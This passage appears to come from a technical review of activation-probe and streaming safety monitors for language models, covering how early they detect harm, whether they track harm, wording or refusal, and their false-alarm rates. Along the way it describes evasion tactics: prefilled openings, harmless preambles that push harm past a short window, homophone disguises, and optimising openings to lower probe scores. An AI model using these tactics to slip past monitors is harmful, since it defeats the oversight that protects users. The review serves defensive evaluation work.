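The labels can cause the same confusion. In one experiment, the automatic judge that decided whether an answer was harmful received only its first five tokens, the same number as the probe. The judge often counted a phrase like "Sure, here's how to" as harmful content, so the probe could match its labels without detecting any harm. When Mitra gave the judge 30 tokens and kept the original layers, the claimed detection rate fell on five of the six models measured, including from 62.5% to 14.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B. A judge should read well past the point where the monitor makes its decision, preferably the whole answer.

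Even the location of the five tokens is unclear. According to the method description, they are the first five tokens the model generates. But Mitra also tested an attack that uses a long supplied preamble to get past the five-token window, which makes sense only if the window starts with the supplied words. If it does, the probe had direct access to the phrases that revealed the attacks.

The figures behind the claim that a single token was enough also suggest that the probe was picking up the answer's opening rather than harm. On Mistral, the reported AUROC was 1.000 when the probe read one token and 0.947 when it averaged 20. This decline is odd for a harm detector, because harmful content should be easier to recognise with more of the answer to read. It would be expected if the probe was picking up the opening, whose traces fade as later tokens enter the average. On Llama the AUROC hardly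 changed, from 0.997 to 0.987. All these figures are withdrawn, so they only suggest that future experiments should check whether detection improves as the probe reads more.

Better evidence that a single token is an unreliable basis for a decision comes from *Latent Undertow* (2026), which studied how typing errors in prompts affect probes. In a stress test, common typos lowered the detection rate by 12 percentage points, at a false-positive rate of 1%, for probes that read a single position. Adjusting the threshold alone did not repair the loss. A typo changes the activations most at the misspelled token, and the change fades quickly over the next few tokens. Reading the activations a little later, after some extra text that the system adds for the probe, closed 95% of the gap. These tests concerned prompts, but an attacker who writes the opening of an answer can put typos in it too.

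### The "structural blindness" argument

Mitra maintains that the errors do not affect the paper's theoretical argument. The argument concerns defences that steer a model towards refusing by changing its activations, but only when those activations look suspicious. One such defence, AlphaSteer, calculates a correction that is close to zero for activations like those of harmless prompts. Mitra argues that if a defence of this type decides when to steer by comparing one layer's activations with a harmless reference, it cannot detect attacks whose activations lie inside that reference, whether it checks once after the prompt or at every token.

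Let h be the activations and B the set of activations that the defence treats as harmless. The defence acts only when h is outside B, so an attack that produces an h inside B does not trigger it.

This is correct but nearly true by definition, and it doesn't depend on how language models work. The same is true of a text filter, which lets through every harmful answer it labels safe, and of a spam filter.

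Mitra's explanation of why steering fails against prefilling depends on a second premise, that prefilling moves the activations into B. Mitra compared activations with and without a supplied opening for 1,000 pairs of request and opening on each model. These measurements are among the withdrawn results, and they did not consistently support the premise anyway. The opening reportedly moved the activations towards AlphaSteer's harmless region in 89.5% of pairs on Llama, but away from it in 92.1% on Mistral.

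Even the Llama result would be incomplete, because activations can move towards a region without ending up inside it. On Mistral the premise seems to be false. Mitra responds that the conclusion holds for both models because the defence misreads the activations in each case, for geometric reasons on Llama and because of unfamiliar inputs on Mistral. But then "blind" means only that the defence failed, and the argument no longer explains why. The retrained models in the circuit-breakers paper also show that a supplied opening need not hide a harmful state, since their activations changed course within the prefilled words. Ordinary models may behave differently.

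The argument also applies to Mitra's own probe. A linear probe halts the answer when w·h + b is above a threshold, so its set B is the harmless half-space where w·h + b is at or below that threshold. Mitra's statement of the result mentions cones, subspaces and null spaces, but the reasoning works for a set of any shape. It also holds when h is an average over five tokens.

Mitra argues for the probe on the grounds that it reads the activations after the supplied opening has taken effect, and along a direction almost unrelated to the one that steering uses. Those could be good reasons to expect it to detect more attacks, but they are empirical, and the theory's conclusion still applies to the probe. Mitra tried an attack that exploits this by generating 21 variants of an opening and keeping the one with the lowest probe score. On Llama, the share of attacks that the probe caught reportedly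 fell from 80% to 65%, but this figure has also since been withdrawn.

The value of any detector depends on how hard it is to find an input that stays inside B and still gets a useful harmful answer out of the model. Researchers can only find that out by attacking the detector.

### How early longer answers give themselves away

With Mitra's experiments withdrawn, the better evidence on timing comes from monitors that read past the first few tokens. *From Judgment to Interference* (June 2025) introduced the Streaming Content Monitor, a separate language model with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters that reads the prompt and then each token of the answer as it appears. Because it is a streaming filter rather than a probe, it shows when harm becomes visible in the text. A probe might detect the harm earlier or later.

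The monitor was trained on FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts and answers. The researchers had a language model judge each sentence of an answer, then labelled every content word (nouns, verbs, adjectives and the like) in the harmful sentences as harmful. This method is crude, since even "water" is labelled harmful whenever it appears in a harmful sentence. The researchers chose it after trying two subtler methods and finding, on checking by hand, that neither produced reasonable labels.

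In the tests, the monitor detected harm after an average of 18% of an answer. It detected about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. The average is higher than the median because a minority of answers took much longer, some until the end.

These percentages amount to many more than five tokens. Harmful answers to harmful prompts in FineHarm average about 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words, or four sentences. Five tokens would be around 1% of such an answer. The harm has also usually begun by the time the monitor stops the answer. In these answers, 46% of the sentences are harmful and harmful words are spread fairly evenly throughout, so the first four sentences would typically include one or two harmful ones.

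Timing figures should also be reported with a false-alarm rate, because a monitor that stopped every answer at the first token would be the fastest. The 7-billion-parameter version missed about 2.8% of harmful answers and flagged about 2.3% of harmless ones. A model of the same size that was trained on complete answers and then run on unfinished ones missed 1.6% of harmful answers but flagged almost 37% of harmless ones.

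The monitor can wait until it has counted k harmful tokens, which makes it slower but more precise. As k increased, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, while the detection rate fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. The researchers tried values up to 10 and chose the one that worked best on a separate part of the data. Even with k = 1, the monitor has to wait for a token that looks harmful.

The data probably make early detection look easier than it would be in general. Almost 99% of the harmful answers in FineHarm are replies to harmful prompts. A rule that flagged every reply to a harmful prompt, without reading the reply, would catch nearly all the harmful answers, and about two thirds of its flags would be correct. The other third would be harmless replies, many of them presumably refusals. So once the monitor has read the prompt, much of its remaining task is to tell whether the model is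 refusing. The first sentence often makes this clear, which is why the first few tokens looked promising.

The main timing result for an actual probe comes from *Stop Early, Spend Less*. Li and Xue report that their probe, which ran while the model was writing, interrupted about 92% of unsafe answers within the first 20% of the generated tokens on Zhuyi, the in-house Chinese dataset. They limited answers to 1,024 tokens, so 20% of the longest ones is about 200 tokens. The result is encouraging, but several things make it hard to know how far it would apply to other systems.

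As in the other live tests on Zhuyi, Qwen3Guard supplied the labels and the researchers tuned the settings on the benchmark itself, so the figure is close to a best case. There were also quite a few false alarms. If the 92% refers to all unsafe answers, the reported F1 of 0.899 implies precision of at most about 88%, so at least one stop in eight interrupted an answer that Qwen3Guard labelled safe.

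If the count includes the reasoning model's chain of thought, the first 20% of tokens could consist mostly of the model restating the request and considering what to do, not of the answer itself. Stopping the model there would still prevent the harm, but it would be closer to judging the prompt than to detecting that an answer had turned dangerous.

The two monitors also differed in language, firing rule and definition of harm, so 92% within the first fifth does not mean the probe was faster than the Streaming Content Monitor. Both results support the claim that, on the kind of harmful answers researchers usually collect, a monitor that keeps running can often stop the answer well before the end, but neither comes close to supporting a decision after five tokens.

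### When the harm comes late

If a monitor stops reading after five tokens, there is a limit to what it can do that no improvement in the probe can remove. The most it can know is

pₙ = P(the answer turns harmful | the prompt and the first n tokens)

with n = 5. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same beginning can lead to different answers. Imagine 100 answers to one ambiguous prompt that all share their first five tokens, of which 30 later turn harmful. Their activations are identical up to that point, so the monitor can stop all of them, including 70 harmless ones, or let all of them through, including 30 harmful ones. A monitor that keeps reading can wait until the answers diverge.

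Five tokens are enough when p₅ is already close to 0 or 1. This is most plausible when the prompt is plainly dangerous and the only open question is whether the model will refuse. Plain prefilling attacks fit this description fairly well because the monitor can read the harmful request in the prompt. A short window is therefore reasonable for that attack, although Mitra's experiments can't show how well it works.

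The first few tokens are much less likely to be enough when the answer opens innocently. *From Judgment to Interference* gives an example of an answer that begins by explaining that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then continues with "However" and a step-by-step guide for people who want to do it anyway. The first five tokens would suggest a responsible answer. The Streaming Content Monitor appears to have learned to give weight to such turning points, which a monitor with a short window would never reach.

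An attacker can also create the delay on purpose. The simplest way is to ask the model to start with several paragraphs of harmless background, or to supply that background as the opening of the answer. When Mitra tested the second version on Mistral, the probe reportedly stopped none of the attacks, and slightly more than half of them succeeded. On Llama it stopped all of them, but also every harmless question with the same preamble. Those figures are withdrawn with the rest, but the weakness does not depend on them, because anyone who knows the length of the window can delay the harmful content until after it.

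Disguised text also delays detection. Li and Xue's probe did not stop roughly 8% of unsafe answers early. These were concentrated in categories such as text that swaps words for others that sound alike, where the unsafe meaning became clear only near the end. Someone trying to avoid a monitor would produce answers like these, so their share could be much higher among real attacks than in a benchmark.

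Harmful answers to innocent prompts are the hardest to assess because there are so few to test on. FineHarm has 160, compared with 12,677 harmful answers to harmful prompts. Missing all 160 would lower a monitor's overall detection rate by little more than one percentage point. The good average timing is therefore very weak evidence of how early a monitor detects harm when the prompt gives no warning.

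A probe needs very little compute for each extra token, so there is little reason to switch it off after the first five. The main drawback of running it longer is lower accuracy, because each new token is another opportunity for a false alarm, and longer texts may be unlike anything in the probe's training data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing types of probe perform poorly when moved from short inputs to long ones, and designed new types to handle the change. A developer who wants to catch harm that appears late in an answer would therefore need to train and test the probe on long answers, including harmless ones and ones that turn harmful only near the end.

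## Does the probe detect harm, wording or the model's own plan to refuse?

A probe can separate harmful from harmless test examples without detecting harm itself, by picking up any signal that usually accompanies harm in the data. One such signal is wording, since harmful requests in public datasets tend to share certain words and phrasings. Another is the model's plan to refuse, because safety-trained models refuse most plainly harmful requests and the activations just before the answer reflect that decision.

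The difference matters on less typical prompts. If someone asks how to kill a frozen computer program, a score that follows wording may be high because of the word "kill", while a score that follows harm should be low. If a fraudster asks how people forge invoices and claims to be preventing fraud, a score that follows harm should be high. But if the model is going to answer because of that claim, a score that follows its plan to refuse will be low. A monitor based on that score catches requests the model would have refused anyway and misses the harmful requests it would answer, which the monitor is meant to catch.

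### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues provide the main evidence that a probe can detect harm separately from refusal. They compared a model's activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template, the fixed markers that the software adds between the request and the answer.

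The model's activations seemed to group by harmfulness at the end of the request and by refusal at the template token. When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for harmful requests it refused, but at the template token they resembled those for harmless requests it answered. When it wrongly refused a harmless request, they first resembled those for harmless requests it answered, then those for harmful requests it refused.

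Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the two signals have different effects. They calculated a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from differences between the average activations of groups of requests. Adding either direction to the activations of a harmless request could make the model refuse, so to distinguish their effects, the researchers added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that the directions have different effects in the three models tested, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but it doesn't show that a score along the harmfulness direction is unaffected by wording.

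Their monitor, Latent Guard, uses the activations at the end of the request. At each of the L layers it measures whether the activations h are closer to the average μ⁺ of 100 harmful requests or the average μ⁻ of 100 harmless ones, and then averages over the layers:

s = (1/L) Σ [cos(h, μ⁺) − cos(h, μ⁻)]

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A positive score means "harmful". On requests that had got past the three models through persuasive framing, Latent Guard caught 41.6%, 65.0% and 75.0%, while Llama Guard 3 caught 0%, 6.8% and 17.8%. But each detector ran at its own threshold, and a later comparison at matched false-positive rates gave a different result. The score hardly changed after Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests.

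### Probes that learn phrasing

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to suspect that many probes rely on wording. The probes were at least 98% accurate on held-out prompts from their training datasets. On two unfamiliar sets of harmful prompts, the same kind of probe recognised at most 43% of the prompts, and sometimes almost none. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar data.

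They also had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of prompts with harmless ones while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8 to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased some of the same harmless prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and almost 100%. The probes had apparently learned the style of the harmful datasets. They had also learned trigger words, and wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of harmless prompts that contain alarming vocabulary.

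Wang and colleagues conclude that this weakness is inherent to probing, but the training data offer a simpler explanation. The harmless examples came from general collections of instructions, so style and topic were enough to separate the two classes. When asked directly, the models themselves classified at least 96.5% of ordinary harmful and harmless prompts correctly. This doesn't prove that the activations the probes read already contained that judgement, because the models may have formed it only when asked.

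In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested probes on pairs of requests about the same topic, one harmful and one harmless, such as deploying malware and analysing it during an authorised investigation. Probes trained on broad datasets had AUROCs above 0.99 on similar data, but between 0.70 and 0.86 on the main set of pairs. Probes trained on matched pairs could tell the two kinds of request apart in all three models where Schwarz tried this. So the activations contained at least some of the missing information, which the original training had not taught the probes to use.

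Better training data may not be enough when the verdict depends on a specific rule. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), even probes trained directly on cases where the detector has to combine a rule with a scenario reached an AUROC of at most 0.67.

Wording that makes a model less likely to refuse a harmful request can also make its monitor less likely to flag it. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote 647 harmful requests in indirect, direct and blunt versions. Google's Gemma-4-31B answered 340 of the indirect versions at least once in eight attempts, but only 12 of the blunt ones. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat prompts, a linear probe caught 67% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused and 21% of those it answered. Llama Guard 3, which had no access to Gemma's activations, caught 26% of the refused requests and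 4% of the answered ones.

A monitor can therefore score refused requests higher without detecting the decision to refuse. Blunt requests are easier for both the model and an outside filter to recognise. Karne also found that softer wording lowered Gemma's score along a harmfulness direction, measured at the end of the request. So even a probe that tracks the model's assessment of harm can miss requests that mislead the model.

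### A comparison with the model's own refusals

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tried to separate these signals in 15 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. It tested 38 activation-based readers, 19 at the end of the request and 19 at the last template token. They included Latent Guard, linear probes, small neural networks and directions built specifically to detect refusal.

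The test prompts were existing requests, reworded so that their surface suggested the wrong label:

| Rewording | Prompts | Median share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with slang, misspellings or other surface changes | 662 | 65% |
| Harmful, with a persuasive justification | 750 | 5% |
| Harmful, inside a jailbreak | 300 | 24% |
| Harmless, inside a jailbreak | 300 | 4% |
| Harmless, with violent or criminal-sounding words | 236 | 4% |

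To find out whether a score follows an individual model's decision, Mishra and colleagues took pairs of models, A and B, and looked only at prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let π_AB be the probability that A's score is higher on a prompt that A refused than on one that A answered, and let π_BA be the same for B. They then calculated

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

Suppose both models had the same score for every prompt. If that score ranked A's refusals higher with probability 0.7, it would rank B's higher with probability 0.3, because the two sets are reversed. Π would then be 0. If instead each model's score ranked its own refusals higher with probability 0.7, Π would be 0.4.

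On the reworded prompts, Latent Guard had a median Π of 0.05 at the end of the request and 0.42 at the template token. For comparison, the model's probability of starting its answer with a typical refusal word had a Π of 0.49. These results support the separation that Zhao and colleagues reported and extend it to more models. The test can't detect a plan to refuse that all the models share. However, every pair of models disagreed on at least 115 prompts, so their plans were far from identical.

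The next comparison treats a model's refusals as a detector of harmful prompts. Refusals have no adjustable threshold, so for each model Mishra and colleagues set every monitor's threshold to flag the same number of harmless prompts as the model had refused, then counted the harmful prompts each monitor caught. The median false-positive rate was 4.5%, or about 24 of the 536 harmless prompts, so the thresholds depend on few examples. The probes and text classifiers in the table were trained on the same 2,000 examples of each class, while Latent Guard used its original 100. All figures are medians over the 15 models.

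| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, end of request | 0.62 | 22.5% |
| Linear probe, end of request | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Neural-network probe, end of request | 0.81 | 36.0% |
| Latent Guard, template token | 0.78 | 43.9% |
| Word-count classifier | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier (neural network) | 0.81 | 34.9% |
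| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 39.5% |

The word-count classifier, which gives more weight to words and two-word phrases that appear in few texts, ranked harm better than the original Latent Guard in every model. It was trained on 20 times as many examples, but training Latent Guard on the larger set raised its median AUROC only to 0.65. The probes did better than the word-count classifier and about as well as the sentence-embedding classifiers, which use a separate model to turn the text into numbers that represent its meaning.

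Llama Guard 3 beat the original Latent Guard in all 15 models, contrary to the earlier result. Much of the difference comes from the thresholds. At its usual threshold, Llama Guard 3 flagged only 11% of the persuasively framed requests whose plain versions it had caught. But its ranking of requests changed little, so lowering the threshold caught many of the ones it had missed.

A probe's results also depend on which harmless prompts are used to set its threshold. With thresholds set on ordinary harmless prompts, a linear probe flagged 72% of the persuasively framed harmful requests that the models had answered, but also 35% of the reworded harmless prompts. Much of its apparent success therefore came from flagging unusual prompts, harmful or not.

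Latent Guard did best at the template token, where it caught a median of 43.9% of the harmful prompts, against 32.1% for refusal. The median gain within a model was 7.4 percentage points, smaller than the 11.8-point gap between the two medians. Latent Guard beat refusal in 12 models and did worse in none. Llama Guard 3 had nearly the same median gain, 6.8 points, without reading the models' activations.

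### Where the extra detections come from

Let r be the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, and let h_ref and h_ans be the shares that the monitor flags among refused and answered harmful prompts. Then

share caught = r · h_ref + (1 − r) · h_ans

Suppose the model refuses 32 of 100 harmful prompts and a monitor flags 90% of those, or about 29. To reach 44, it must also flag 15 of the 68 prompts that the model answered, which is about 22%. Subtracting r from both sides gives the gain over refusal:

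gain = (1 − r) · h_ans − r · (1 − h_ref)

Any gain from the probe must come from prompts that the model answered. At the template token, Latent Guard caught a median of 94% of refused prompts and 18% of answered ones. Together, these rates imply that it caught about 42 of every 100 prompts, slightly below the reported median because medians don't combine exactly.

How "answered" is defined therefore matters a great deal. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. A separate language model then assessed 135 replies to harmful prompts that had been counted as answers, and rated only 13 as giving harmful help. Most of the others gave partial or sanitised answers, or refused in words that weren't on the list. For example, Qwen3-8B responded to a request for statistics about unintelligent blondes by saying there was no credible evidence. Latent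 Guard flagged the prompt at the template token, and the model effectively refused it, but the reply was counted as an answer.

Some of the gain did come from detecting compliance. The 135 replies were sampled from answers in general, not from those Latent Guard had flagged. Mishra and colleagues read the openings of 12 flagged replies and found that three or four complied outright. This sample is too small to estimate what proportion of flagged replies complied.

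Other results also suggest that the probe detects the model's decision to refuse. Directions built to detect refusal caught 40 to 45%, about as many as Latent Guard at the same position. Of the 38 readers, those with Π of at least 0.25 had median gains of 4 to 10 points, while those with Π of 0.18 or less gained at most 3. Latent Guard's gain over refusal began in the same middle layers where its score began to follow the model's decision.

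Training linear probes on more examples labelled for harm made them worse at the template token. Their median gain fell from 8.2 points with 100 examples per class to 3.2 with 500, and became a 2.5-point loss with 2,000. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to the probes moving away from the refusal signal. The choice of examples may also have contributed, because much of the harmless training data came from benchmarks of requests that only sound harmful. Karne found that adding such examples to a text filter's training data could make it miss indirectly worded harm.

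Latent Guard raised a false alarm at a different position in each of two models on a harmless prompt asking for synonyms of "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered the prompt, and the false alarm came only at the end of the request, presumably because of the word "murder". Gemma-3-12B refused it, and the false alarm came only at the template token, where Latent Guard repeated the model's mistake.

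Matching the model's refusal rate doesn't make an independent monitor useless, because operators use monitors in addition to refusals. Compare Latent Guard's rates at the template token with an invented monitor that is less closely tied to the model's decision:

| Monitor | Flags among 32 refused | Flags among 68 answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, template token | 30 | 12 | 42 |
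| Invented monitor | 19 | 13 | 32 |

The invented monitor only ties with refusal, but it makes one more useful catch than Latent Guard. Its false alarms might be more disruptive, since fewer of them would fall on harmless prompts that the model was going to refuse anyway. For a monitor that supplements refusals, h_ans and the number of newly blocked harmless prompts are more informative than the total caught.

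### Signals that text classifiers miss

The probes' one clear advantage over the text classifiers was on persuasively framed requests, where linear probes at the end of the request had an AUROC 0.11 higher than sentence-embedding classifiers trained on the same examples. The advantage appeared in all 15 models but required 2,000 examples per class. Some information about disguised requests therefore seems easier to extract from activations than from standard text embeddings.

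A stronger text classifier might still find that information. Mishra and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial classifier that compares the prompt with a written definition of harm. At the same false-positive rates, Jev caught 66.8% of harmful prompts, including 52% of those the models had answered. Its developer, TypeSafe, has not published Jev's size or training data, so it is unclear whether Jev needs similar computing resources to the other monitors. Still, the result shows that the text contains much more evidence of harm than most of the tested monitors used.

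### Once the answer has begun

Most of this evidence concerns activations before the first generated token. It applies directly to probes that screen prompts, but only partly to probes that monitor the answer as it is generated, because the answer adds new information. For example, a user can present a request for forged invoices as fraud prevention, but a useful answer has to explain how to forge them. The activations during that explanation reflect its content as well as the pretext.

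The relation between refusal and harm can also reverse. In datasets of labelled prompts, refusal usually accompanies a harmful request, so a probe trained on these prompts gives refusals a higher score. In a dataset that labels answers, a refusal is a harmless answer, so signs of refusal should lower the score. The probe might then learn to detect compliance instead of harm, which would mainly cause false alarms on harmless answers. If developers label the request but apply the probe during the answer, refusal can still raise the score.

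The circuit-breakers experiments provide some direct evidence that probes can do more than repeat the model's own refusals. The linear probe in those tests greatly reduced Mistral's compliance with attacks, which it could do only by stopping answers in which the model was complying.

A model may also have a separate internal signal while it produces harmful content. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and Zheng (2026) greatly reduced harmful compliance by removing a small set of model parameters, with limited damage to other abilities. They found that producing harmful answers was separable from recognising harmfulness. A probe applied while the model writes its answer might therefore detect activity that is weak or absent while the model reads the request, but these experiments did not test such a probe.

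*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports a related result for diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of an answer over several rounds instead of writing one token at a time. A classifier that read the positions reserved for the answer gave a median score of 0.998 when the model complied with a harmful request and 0.008 when it refused a harmless one. A refusal detector would do the opposite. But the classifier read those positions before the model had filled in any of them, so this too is evidence about the model's state before it answers.

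Wording can still mislead a probe during the answer, as with the fictional disease "Neo-Ebola", and Mitra's withdrawn results raised the same concern about opening words. Researchers could test for these problems by sampling many answers to a harmful prompt that the model sometimes refuses. If a probe scores the refusals and the harmful answers similarly, it is responding mostly to the prompt they share. Researchers could also repeat the test with a harmless prompt that the model sometimes refuses. A probe that detects harm should score all of those answers low, while one that detects compliance will flag the helpful ones.

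## How often are harmless answers stopped?

Published false-alarm rates for probe-based monitors range from zero to almost 99%, mostly because researchers tested the monitors on different harmless text. A rate is hard to interpret without a description of that text.

### Rates on live traffic

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, a text-only system from 2025, refused 0.38% of production queries, or about one in 260. Cunningham and colleagues cite that figure and report a rate of 0.05%, or one in 2,000, for the 2026 system that combines a probe with a text classifier. The newer rate comes from the month-long shadow deployment on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

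In a shadow deployment, the monitor runs on real conversations and records its decisions but doesn't affect the answers users get. The 0.05% is therefore the share of queries that the system would have refused. A shadow deployment is a safe way to test a threshold. Because the answer continues past the point where the monitor would have stopped it, a reviewer can also read the rest and judge whether stopping it would have been a mistake.

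The share of all queries that a monitor wrongly flags can't exceed its flag rate, because wrongly flagged queries are a subset of flagged queries. A system with a flag rate of 0.05% flags 500 of every million queries, so even if all 500 were harmless, it would wrongly flag 0.05% of traffic. The false-positive rate can be slightly higher than the flag rate, because it is a share of harmless queries only. If 1% of the million queries were harmful, the false-positive rate could be at most 500/990,000, or about 0.0505%.

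The operator can get an estimate instead of a limit by having people read a sample of the flagged exchanges. If 120 out of 200 were harmless, about 60% of flags would be mistakes, and about 0.03% of all traffic would be wrongly flagged. This takes far less reading than looking for false alarms in a random sample of all traffic, where 200 exchanges would probably contain none.

The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% is weak evidence that probes reduce refusals. Cunningham and colleagues also report production refusal rates for three systems without a probe, which were 0.073% for their version of the earlier design and 0.038% and 0.036% for two newer ones. The system with the probe, at 0.05%, refused slightly more often than the two text-only systems that came just before it.

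The first two of these systems had thresholds set so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, but on production traffic one refused almost twice as much as the other. Differences in traffic may explain some of that gap, but the rate on WildChat is evidently only a rough guide to the rate in production.

The 0.05% rate is for the probe and the second classifier together. The probe alone sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, 110 times as much as the system finally flagged. An operator who let the probe stop answers by itself would need a much higher threshold, and would therefore miss more attacks.

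The system also screens only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Few conversations involve these subjects, so most traffic is easy to recognize as harmless. The false alarms probably fall mainly on people who work in related fields. In offline tests, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. If 1% of queries were ordinary questions about chemistry and biology, and all the flags fell on them, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of those questions were refused.

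### An average over seven benchmarks

Published benchmarks often report the false-alarm rate separately for each kind of text, which shows where false alarms are concentrated. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) describes HERALD, a monitor that reads the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. At each layer, it measures how closely the activations align with a direction associated with harm. It summarises how that alignment changes across the layers in seven numbers, such as the total rise and the layer where the signal first appears, and a very small neural network uses these numbers to classify the prompt. Because HERALD acts before the model writes anything, a false alarm blocks a harmless question instead of cutting an answer short.

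Mohammad and Bayazıt report the share of harmless prompts that HERALD correctly passed on seven test sets. Subtracting those figures from 100% gives the false-positive rates:

| Test set | Kind of prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Range over four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | General instructions | 5.3% | 2.9–6.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 2.2% | 2.1–2.9% |
| BBH | Difficult reasoning problems | 0.6% | 0.4–0.6% |
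| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | 0.4% | 0.3–0.6% |
| MT-Bench | Conversations | 0% | 0–1.2% |
| Codex | Code | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 1.2% | 1.1–1.4% |

From the averages, Mohammad and Bayazıt conclude that HERALD wrongly flags fewer than 1.5% of harmless prompts. But an average of this kind gives every test set the same weight, and no service has traffic that is one seventh school mathematics. The rate that a service would see is

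r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₇r₇

where each w is the share of its traffic that resembles one test set and each r is the rate on that set. For a coding assistant, r would be close to zero. For a general chatbot with 80% of its traffic like Alpaca and 20% like the code set, it would be 4.2%, more than three times the average.

The mathematics and code sets are also easy to pass, because their prompts look nothing like harmful requests. XSTest is harder because it includes 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as questions about "killing" a computer process. Mohammad and Bayazıt say that HERALD correctly passes the vast majority of these, but they report only F1 scores, which don't show the false-positive rate.

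### Same topic, alarming words, odd wrappers

XSTest and a similar set called OR-Bench are standard ways to test for over-refusal, the habit of refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. Passing such a test doesn't guarantee much about other difficult requests, as Schwarz found with the matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests on one topic. Schwarz trained probes for five models on plainly harmful requests and ordinary instructions, and set each threshold so that the probe would catch about 95% of the plainly harmful ones. The thresholds then stayed fixed. These are the numbers of harmless requests that the probes blocked:

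| Model | XSTest, out of 250 | Same-topic requests, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 69 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 57 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1 | 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0 | 48 |

The probe for Llama appeared flawless on XSTest but blocked nearly every legitimate request on a sensitive topic. One possible reason is that these requests resemble the harmful ones they are paired with in phrasing as well as topic, while the XSTest prompts are mostly short questions. A probe that had learned the style of harmful requests would produce this pattern. The good XSTest result may not carry over to other probes, since those that Wang and colleagues tested were often misled by alarming words.

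Other types of probe, trained on the same data with thresholds chosen in the same way, blocked at most 21% of the harmless same-topic requests. But they caught only 20 to 67% of the harmful ones, compared with at least 94% for the probes in the table. Schwarz also tried two methods that used a larger collection of requests, covering 43 categories. On the part of the collection used to set their thresholds, they blocked one of 479 harmless requests (0.2%). On the 70 harmless same-topic requests, they blocked between 9 and 18 (13 to 26%). Reporting only the first figure would therefore understate the false alarm rate for users who make such requests by a factor of at least 60.

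These pairs are synthetic and deliberately difficult, so the rates can't be used to predict how often a public chatbot would refuse people. The rates are more relevant to a security firm or a team of content moderators, whose ordinary work looks much like the harmless half of the pairs.

Easy harmless examples can also lead developers to choose the wrong layer for a probe. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) compared probes trained on different layers of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The probes did best in the early to middle layers when the harmless examples were easy, but in substantially later layers when they were hard, perhaps because a model needs more computation to work out what a request means than to recognize its words. A developer who used easy examples to choose the layer could therefore end up with a probe that mostly detects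 surface features. Easy examples also hid a loss of accuracy when probes trained in English were applied to languages with less training text.

One remedy is to add hard harmless examples to the training data. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) concerns a related task, detecting malicious instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads. For each attack of one type, the researchers added a clean twin, which had the same material at the same point in the conversation but no attack. The classifier's score on their twin test, where lower is better, fell from 59 to 17.

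A probe trained and calibrated on one kind of difficult harmless text can still raise false alarms on other kinds. Mishra and colleagues trained linear probes on harmless examples that came largely from over-refusal benchmarks. They set each threshold so that the probe flagged as many alarming-sounding harmless prompts as the model refused. At those thresholds, the probes flagged a median of 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, while the models refused only about 4% of them. One flagged request was a question about Stephen Hawking's contributions to science, wrapped in a fake system upgrade addressed to a "privileged AI". The researchers concluded that the probes had moved their false alarms from one kind of prompt to another instead of reducing them. That particular request is presumably rare, but elaborate role-play prompts are common enough for such false alarms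 to matter.

Length makes a difference too when the monitor runs throughout the answer. Suppose each token has a small, independent chance q of setting off a false alarm. The chance of at least one in T tokens is

1 − (1 − q)ᵀ

If the chance of a false alarm at each token (q) is one in 100,000 and tokens are independent, a 500-token answer has a 0.5% chance of being wrongly stopped and a 20,000-token document has an 18% chance. Real scores are not independent from one token to the next, and smoothing removes some isolated spikes, so the risk may well grow more slowly with length. But a rate measured on short exchanges can still be far too low for someone who has the model draft a long report. The benchmark rates above don't measure this effect, because HERALD reads only the end of the prompt and Schwarz's main probes read at most the first 64 tokens of a request.

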